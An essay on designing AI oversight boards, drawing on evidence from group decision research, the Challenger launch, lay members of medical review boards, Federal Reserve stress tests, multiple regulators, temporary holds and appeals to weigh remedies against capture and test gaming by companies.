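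In an experiment where groups of students chose a candidate, 83% of groups chose the best one when every student had all the information. In another version, each student saw all four of that candidate's bad points but only two of the eight good ones. The members of each group still had all the information they needed between them, but only 24% of groups chose the best candidate. Students mostly failed to bring out what they individually knew during discussion.

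Stasser and Titus later suggested a simple explanation. If each person who knows a fact mentions it with probability p, and n people know it, the chance that the group hears it is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If each of nine board members independently has a 20% chance of mentioning a fact they know, a fact known to all nine comes up 87% of the time, and a fact known to only one comes up 20% of the time. A board's only member with hospital experience may therefore fail to influence it even if nobody wants to silence her.

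Li Lu, Connie Yuan and Poppy McLeod combined 65 studies in 2012 and found that groups with divided information were about eight times less likely to find the best answer than fully informed ones. Most of these studies used short laboratory tasks, whereas a real board has time to ask each member for a written assessment. Stefan Schulz-Hardt and colleagues found in 2006 that groups made better decisions when their members began with different preferences, even if nobody had started with the right one, so a dissenter who is wrong can still be useful.

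### Lay members of medical research boards

American boards that review medical research must include at least one member whose main concerns are not scientific and one with no other tie to the institution. One person can fill both roles. These boards can veto studies, so their lay members have more formal power than most outside advisers to AI companies.

In practice, lay members' influence seems modest. In a 2003 study, Sohini Sengupta and Bernard Lo interviewed 32 lay and outside members. Most valued the work, and many saw their main job as making consent forms understandable, but some said scientists treated them with little respect. Charles Lidz and colleagues observed board meetings at American medical centres and reported in 2012 that community members took less part in discussion than other members and were less often the main reviewers of a study.

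Lay members may have had an effect even though they spoke less, because researchers may write clearer forms when they know an outsider will read them. But a member who reviews the consent form after scientists have judged the risks has little say over those risks, which matter most. An AI board could repeat this mistake if it asked its community member to comment on a public notice but left engineers to judge the model's danger.

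### The engineers before the Challenger launch

On 27 January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the space shuttle's booster rockets, advised NASA not to launch Challenger the next morning. They feared that cold would stiffen the rubber seals in the boosters, and they didn't want to launch below 53°F (12°C), the temperature of the coldest previous launch.

NASA managers challenged the advice during a conference call, and Thiokol asked for a break to discuss it privately. Two engineers, Roger Boisjoly and Arnie Thompson, argued again for a delay. A senior manager then told the vice-president of engineering to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers made the decision without polling the engineers, and Thiokol told NASA to go ahead. Challenger launched at about 36°F (2°C) and broke apart 73 seconds later, killing all seven people on board.

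The engineers took part in the discussion but had no vote. The presidential commission that investigated the disaster found that the officials who made the final launch decision didn't know about Thiokol's original recommendation or the engineers' continued opposition. No one can say whether those officials would have delayed the launch, but they never had the chance to ask why Thiokol had changed its advice.

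The sociologist Diane Vaughan later argued that engineers and managers had both come to accept damage to the seals as normal over several years, and that the managers hadn't knowingly risked lives to keep to a schedule. The engineers also made a weaker case than the evidence allowed, because they didn't compare flights with damage to flights without it. The commission made that comparison and found damage on all four flights at 63°F or below, but on only three of twenty at 66°F or above. A better hearing would have included time to assemble that evidence.

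### Reserved seats

India provides unusually good evidence that reserved positions can change decisions. Since the 1990s it has reserved a third of village council leaderships for women, in effect choosing the villages at random. In a 2004 study of two states, Raghabendra Chattopadhyay and Esther Duflo found that councils required to have a woman leader invested more in what local women had asked for, especially drinking water.

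But those women led their councils, while a community representative on an AI board would typically have one seat in nine. The voting rule affects how much that representative can do. In a 2012 experiment, Christopher Karpowitz, Tali Mendelberg and Lee Shaker assigned people to 94 groups of five. Outnumbered women spoke much less than men when groups decided by majority, but that gap disappeared when groups had to be unanimous. Outnumbered members may therefore speak less partly because the majority doesn't need their votes.

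Sahoo and colleagues would go further and give communities exposed to surveillance or autonomous weapons decision power equal to that of technical experts. They argue that these communities know things about how people use such systems that outside experts miss. That is plausible, but a community's members may disagree, and someone has to choose who speaks for them. If a company chooses, it can pick a friendly representative.

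### Published dissents

NASA's senior officials could have learned from a written dissent what Thiokol's engineers thought. On an AI board, written dissents would also let a regulator check later whether a danger was foreseeable, and the majority might prepare its reasons more carefully if it expected a published reply.

Publishing everything that members say can discourage dissent. In 1993 the US Federal Reserve agreed to publish transcripts of its interest-rate meetings after a five-year delay. In 2008 Ellen Meade and David Stasavage found that members had become less likely to voice disagreement with the chairman's proposals after this change. Stephen Hansen, Michael McMahon and Andrea Prat later found that less experienced members prepared more thoroughly but also conformed more. An AI oversight board could avoid some of this effect by keeping its discussions private and publishing only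 votes and signed dissents, after removing any details that would help an attacker.

### Delaying vetoes

A delaying veto lets a minority postpone a decision but not stop it. National parliaments in the EU have a similar power. If parliaments with a third of the available votes object that a proposed law belongs at national level, the European Commission must review the proposal, but it can then proceed. In the ten years after this rule took effect in 2009, parliaments forced three reviews. The Commission kept two of the proposals and withdrew the other, on the right to strike, but said it did so because the proposal lacked political support, not because the parliaments were right.

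Any four members of the nine-member board could have the right to postpone a release once, for 30 days, if they named a test they wanted run in that time. This would protect them less than a full veto, because the majority would still make the final decision. It would be most useful when the four had a specific doubt that a test could settle, and least useful when the two sides disagreed about how much risk to accept. The four could also threaten a delay to win unrelated concessions, since 30 days would cost the company $300 million if the model earned $10 million a day.

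### Seats without power

Inviting critics to join a body can make its decisions look fairer without changing them. An experiment by Allan Lind, Ruth Kanfer and Christopher Earley, published in 1990, supports this. They gave students a task and a goal for how much work to do. Some students could comment before the goal was set, some only afterwards, when it was too late to change it, and some not at all. Those who commented too late still thought the procedure fairer than those who couldn't comment did.

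Critics may still sometimes have good reason to accept a powerless seat. They may learn things they couldn't learn outside, and they can resign in public, as nine members of Axon's ethics board did over its plan for armed drones. But both advantages depend on being free to talk. The union and consumer representatives in Europe's standards process have no vote, and the code of conduct limits what they can reveal about who opposed them, so they would find it hard to prove that the national delegations had ignored their objections.

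## How a safeguard against one failure can worsen another

When people who were excluded from an oversight body gain a vote on it, the body may learn more but find it harder to reach a decision. Remedies for capture and gaming can have similar side effects.

### Fixed rules and captured officials

Suppose a board must refuse any model that scores below 80 on a safety test. A member who wants to help the company can't quietly approve a model that scored 75, because anyone can compare the score with the rule. But the company now knows what score it needs, and the rule makes models safer only if making them safer is the easiest way to raise the score.

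A board with more discretion could reject a score that looks patched, but it could also excuse a bad one. *The Politics of Government Decision Making* (Laffont and Tirole, 1988) studies how much freedom to give a monopoly's regulator when the regulator may side with the industry. In their model, the answer depends on how much damage collusion does and how well watchdog groups can challenge the regulator at hearings. By the same reasoning, an AI board that works in secret needs fixed rules more than one whose decisions outsiders can contest. However, the economist Pablo Spiller argues that fear of opportunism makes regulation more rigid, formalistic and prone to conflict.

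Mehta's proposal for AI companies' internal systems keeps numerical measures but is meant to make them harder to game. Safeguards would depend on measures taken over the past few weeks or quarters, so a company would gain less from one good result. If its score was 60 for three quarters and 90 after a hasty patch in the fourth, the average would be 67.5. A dangerous test result could still tighten the safeguards at once.

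One of Mehta's measures counts the hours that experts spend trying to make a model misbehave. It multiplies the hours by a weight for the testers' independence and another for their access. Full access counts as 1 and ordinary use through a public interface as 0.2. A company could therefore replace 100 hours of testing with full access with 500 hours through the public interface, using equally independent testers, and get the same total. Mehta calls the weights placeholders and suggests discounting hours that repeat earlier work. But someone would have to judge what counts as a repeat, which brings back some of the discretion.

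### Secret tests

Keeping test questions secret prevents a company from training its model on them, but it also protects the people who set and mark the test from scrutiny. If a captured official marked one company generously and its rival harshly, outsiders would struggle to notice.

The US Federal Reserve has had this argument over its bank stress tests. Each year it estimates how much capital every large bank would lose in a hypothetical severe recession, and the results help set how much capital the bank must hold. The Fed used to keep important details of its models secret. Banking groups sued in December 2024, and in October 2025 the Fed proposed to publish the models and invite comments on them.

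Michael Barr, a Fed governor, cast the only vote against the proposal. In his *Statement on Proposals to Enhance the Transparency and Public Accountability* (2025), he predicted that banks would move into assets whose risks the published models underestimate. They might also take out temporary hedges that they could not maintain in a real crisis. If many banks favoured the same assets, the whole system could become more fragile. The Fed could not make the models secret again if publication turned out to be a mistake.

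Michelle Bowman, the Fed's vice chair for supervision, complained that the old programme had "limited transparency, unreasonable year-over-year volatility" and no meaningful appeals, according to ABA Banking Journal (2025). Another governor, Waller (2025), argued in *Statement on Proposals to Enhance the Transparency and Public Accountability* that disclosure would improve both accountability and the models. They had a point, since a bank that suddenly needs more capital can't tell whether the increase reflects a real risk or an error in a secret model.

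The Fed adopted the stress test changes by six votes to one on 30 September 2026 (Campbell, 2026, *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*). The Fed expects them to halve the year-to-year swings in capital requirements without materially changing the overall level (鲍, *美联储6比1投票通过压力测试改革*). Banks with large trading businesses will face two hypothetical market shocks each year, and the one that causes the larger loss will count, so a bank that prepares for only one could still do badly.

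It is too early to say whether Barr was right about gaming. *Banks ace stress test, but no capital changes at stake* (Campbell, 2026) reports that the largest banks' total capital fell less in the June 2026 test than in any other since the Federal Reserve reformed the tests in 2020. But the banks may simply have been stronger, or the test easier. Barr had called the proposed 2026 scenario mild compared with earlier ones, and the Fed then reduced some of the scenario's market shocks. It would be better evidence of gaming if banks shifted into the assets whose risks the published models underestimate.

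Christopher Appel, a former Fed official now at the campaign group Better Markets, wants the Fed to stop using the test to set capital requirements. He would instead use it as a flexible way to find weaknesses and challenge banks' assumptions. An AI board could likewise publish the test that companies must pass and keep a second, secret test to decide where to investigate further. It could also show the secret questions to an outside inspector and publish them once it stopped using them. Companies would learn little in advance, and the inspector could check that the board treated all companies equally.

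### Two bodies that can each block a release

Adding a second overseer can protect against capture, because a company that captures one may still fail to capture the other. Suppose an oversight body wrongly approves an unsafe model with probability 0.2 and wrongly blocks a safe one with probability 0.1. The government adds a second body with the same error rates, and either can block a release. If their errors are independent, the chance that both approve an unsafe model is 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.04. But a safe model now needs both approvals, so its chance of being blocked rises to 1 − 0.9 × 0.9, or 0.19.

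| Arrangement | Unsafe models released | Safe models blocked |
|---|---|---|
| One body | 20% | 10% |
| Two bodies, independent errors | 4% | 19% |
| Two bodies, errors with a correlation of 0.5 | 12% | 14.5% |
| Two bodies, errors that coincide perfectly | 20% | 10% |
| Five bodies, independent errors | 0.03% | 41% |

Whether the second body is worth having depends on how common unsafe models are and how much harm they do. Laffont (2000), in *Multiregulation and Development*, gives a condition based on work by the economists Raaj Sah and Joseph Stiglitz. Let ν be the share of models that are safe, W the benefit of releasing a safe one and V the harm from releasing an unsafe one. Leaving aside the cost of running it, a second body with a veto helps if

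(1 − ν) × 0.2 × 0.8 × V > ν × 0.1 × 0.9 × W.

If 90% of models are safe, V must be more than about 5 times W. If 99% are safe, it must be more than about 56 times W. A second veto therefore makes more sense for a model that might help someone start an epidemic than for a routine update to a chatbot.

The last calculation assumes that the two bodies make mistakes independently, but shared funding, staff or evidence can lead both to make the same mistake. If the same company pays both, each has the same reason to overlook an awkward result. Assigning auditors at random would weaken that incentive, but they could still miss the same dangers if they had all trained in the same few laboratories and learned to look for the same things. If both bodies rely on the company's own file, one false or missing page can mislead them both.

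Suppose there is a 10% chance that the file hides the danger from everyone who reads it. When it doesn't, each body still has an 11% chance of missing the danger, so each misses it about 20% of the time overall. Two bodies would both miss it about 11% of the time, instead of the 4% expected if their errors were independent. The government could not bring the figure below 10% by adding more bodies while they all relied on that file.

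Even oversight bodies that share nothing may fail on the same hard cases, because a danger that is hard for one competent evaluator to notice is probably hard for another. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite an experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson in which 27 programs, written separately to the same specification, failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

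### Dividing powers between regulators

A second body can make capture harder without having a veto. Laffont and Martimort's *Separation of Regulators Against Collusive Behavior* (1999) showed that splitting supervision among several self-interested regulators can make secret deals with a firm less attractive. A related model by Laffont and Mathieu Meleu shows how this can work.

In the earlier example, a company would lose $1 billion if proof of a danger came out, and could get at most $1 million to a supervisor in return for silence. Suppose the danger is real and there are two independent ways to look for proof, each of which succeeds half the time. A single supervisor who uses both finds proof 75% of the time. To keep that supervisor honest, the government must pay $1 million for each report of proof, or $750,000 on average.

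Now suppose two supervisors use one method each. When both find proof, bribing one to stay silent achieves nothing, because the other will report it. The government can therefore limit its promise of $1 million to cases where only one supervisor reports proof. This happens 50% of the time, so the average cost falls to $500,000.

If the two supervisors always see the same evidence, they are harder to bribe because neither is ever the only one with proof. The government still has to promise the reward, but it never has to pay it. However, both supervisors miss the danger 50% of the time, compared with 25% if their evidence were independent.

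These results depend on the strong assumptions that supervisors can hide proof but not forge it, and that each must decide whether to make a deal before learning what the other has found. If they can share their findings first, the saving in this model disappears. Laffont and Martimort's result also requires regulators to offer only deals that the firm would accept whatever its private circumstances.

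Laffont thought the biggest weakness was the assumption that regulators don't collude with each other, since two that colluded perfectly would behave like one. He also warned that officials who supervise each other can easily trade favours. A government can make such deals harder by giving the officials different information, so that neither knows what the other could reveal.

Separation can also make the outcome less efficient, as *Renegotiation design with multiple regulators* (Martimort, 1999) shows in a model comparing two regulators with one. *Corruption and optimal regulation under common agency* (Hemsley, 2016) finds that separating self-interested regulators is best when the projects they regulate are large. A frontier model might count as a large project, but these results are theoretical, and nobody has tested them on AI overseers.

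In its article on a new AI regulator, the Council on Foreign Relations proposes dividing the work into safety specifications, testing infrastructure and evaluation. Only money from outside the industry would fund the specifications, so companies would not be paying the people who define "safe". Companies would pay for testing tools that all evaluators could use. But a fault in these shared tools could mislead every evaluator at once, so evaluators would need some tools of their own.

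### Small expert boards

Five specialists can meet at short notice and decide on a release within days. Many people seem content to leave such decisions to experts. In a survey by Fathom, a group that promotes independent verification of AI, 56% of Americans trusted independent experts to develop guardrails (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026, *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*).

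Specialists may still leave out risks that matter to everyone else. Kalkar and colleagues found that American laws and bills on independent verification concentrate on frontier companies and catastrophic risks. Illinois, for example, will require annual outside audits of catastrophic risk at large developers from 2028. Such an audit will be little help to someone whom a hiring program wrongly rejects. This gap is real, although Kalkar and colleagues work for organisations involved in AI evaluation, which might gain business from a wider remit.

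Kalkar and colleagues propose that lawmakers decide which risks need independent checks, and that experts decide only whether a system meets the requirements. The public could argue about priorities beforehand without slowing each release. This works less well if lawmakers leave the requirements vague, because the experts must then decide how much risk is acceptable.

Public consultation on technical details takes time. In February 2026 the Federal Reserve (2026) kept banks' existing capital buffers in place until 2027 so it could first consider comments on its models. Barr (2026), in *Statements on Stress Test Capital Buffer Extension and Final 2026 Stress Test*, objected that this froze the buffers at outdated levels.

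A consultation can also increase industry's influence. Barr warned in 2025 that banks would object to the parts of the models that raised their capital requirements and ignore the parts that underestimated risk. If hardly anyone else had the time or skill to comment, the Fed would hear mostly from banks. A small board that consulted a few well-prepared critics might do better than one that invited comments from everyone.

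### Holds that lapse unless renewed

A temporary hold gives overseers time to investigate without letting one objector stop a release permanently. Hassabis's proposed thirty-day review of AI models would work somewhat like this. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, the review would start as voluntary and become a condition of release in the United States once it had proved effective. The proposed body does not exist yet, so evidence about temporary holds has to come from other fields.

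In the United States, companies planning a large merger must notify the government and usually wait 30 days. If officials ask for more information, the wait continues until 30 days after the companies supply it, so stalling doesn't help them. Congress exempted many smaller mergers from this process starting in February 2001. The economist Thomas Wollmann found that mergers between competitors then increased among the newly exempt deals. A hold like this can therefore deter harmful deals even if it usually lapses without a challenge, although the duty to notify may account for much of this effect.

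In the United States, for example, federal law lets a gun dealer complete a sale if the FBI hasn't reached a decision on the buyer's background check within three business days. In April 2015 Dylann Roof bought a pistol this way because the FBI hadn't found a record that would have barred him. Two months later he killed nine people at a church in Charleston. The Government Accountability Office found that over ten years, about 6,700 guns had gone to people with disqualifying domestic violence records because checks took too long.

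Holds can also become permanent if renewal is too easy. An American national emergency ends after a year unless the president renews it, but presidents have renewed the one declared over Iran in 1979 every year for more than four decades. The president, who benefits from the powers, only has to publish a notice. An AI board could require its members to vote again and name an unfinished test before each renewal. It could also start the hold's time limit only when the company has handed over the necessary information.

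### Expert decisions with a public appeal

An appeal lets a small board decide quickly and gives people outside it a chance to challenge the result. At the European Patent Office, expert examiners grant patents, and almost anyone can then file an objection within nine months. Historically, the office has revoked roughly a third of the patents that people challenged, narrowed another third and left the rest unchanged. The process therefore corrects some mistakes, though these figures don't mean that two-thirds of all patents are faulty, because challengers choose patents that look weak.

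Most people who challenge a patent are competitors with money at stake. Cases often take years, and the patent usually stays in force in the meantime. Millions of people could be using an AI model within days of its release, so an appeal this slow would come too late unless the release waited for it.

The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which advises the English health service on which treatments to fund, hears appeals before its advice becomes final. In 2006 it proposed limiting several Alzheimer's drugs to people with moderate disease. NICE's panel rejected appeals from drug companies and patient groups. One company, Eisai, then went to court because NICE would not give it a working copy of the computer model behind the decision. The Court of Appeal ruled in 2008 that NICE's refusal was unfair.

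NICE released the model but kept the restriction until 2011, when a new review extended the drugs to people with mild disease. The court case let outsiders examine the experts' reasoning, but bringing it required a company that could afford a lawsuit. If an AI board refused approval, the company would have a strong reason to appeal, while the people put at risk by an approval might not know about it. The board could balance this by publishing its approvals before they took effect and funding appeals from affected groups.

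### Rules with published exceptions

Officials can also follow a fixed rule unless they publish a reason to depart from it. Mehta borrows this idea from the international Basel rules for banks. Under those rules, national authorities decide how much extra capital banks should build up in good times, and must publish a standard guide based on how far lending has risen above its long-term trend. They can depart from the guide but must explain their decision.

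In Britain, lending was well below its trend after the 2008 crisis, so the guide pointed to an extra buffer of zero. The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee thought the guide was misleading and had raised the buffer to 1% by late 2018. When the pandemic struck in March 2020, the committee cut the buffer to zero to help banks keep lending. If it had followed the guide, it would have had nothing to cut. The committee used its discretion well, but it departed from the rule to be stricter, and captured officials would want to be more lenient.

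Britain's corporate governance code shows how weak a duty to explain can be. Listed companies must follow the code or say why they haven't. Sridhar Arcot, Valentina Bruno and Antoine Faure-Grimaud studied large companies between 1998 and 2004 and found that compliance rose. They also found that companies departing from the code often gave shareholders stock explanations with very little information.

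A nine-member AI board could let a simple majority delay a model that a fixed rule would allow, but require seven votes to approve a model that had failed a test. The board would also have to publish its reason for the approval and name the evidence that justified the exception. A regulator could suspend the approval if that evidence was missing, so a stock explanation would be much less useful to a captured board.
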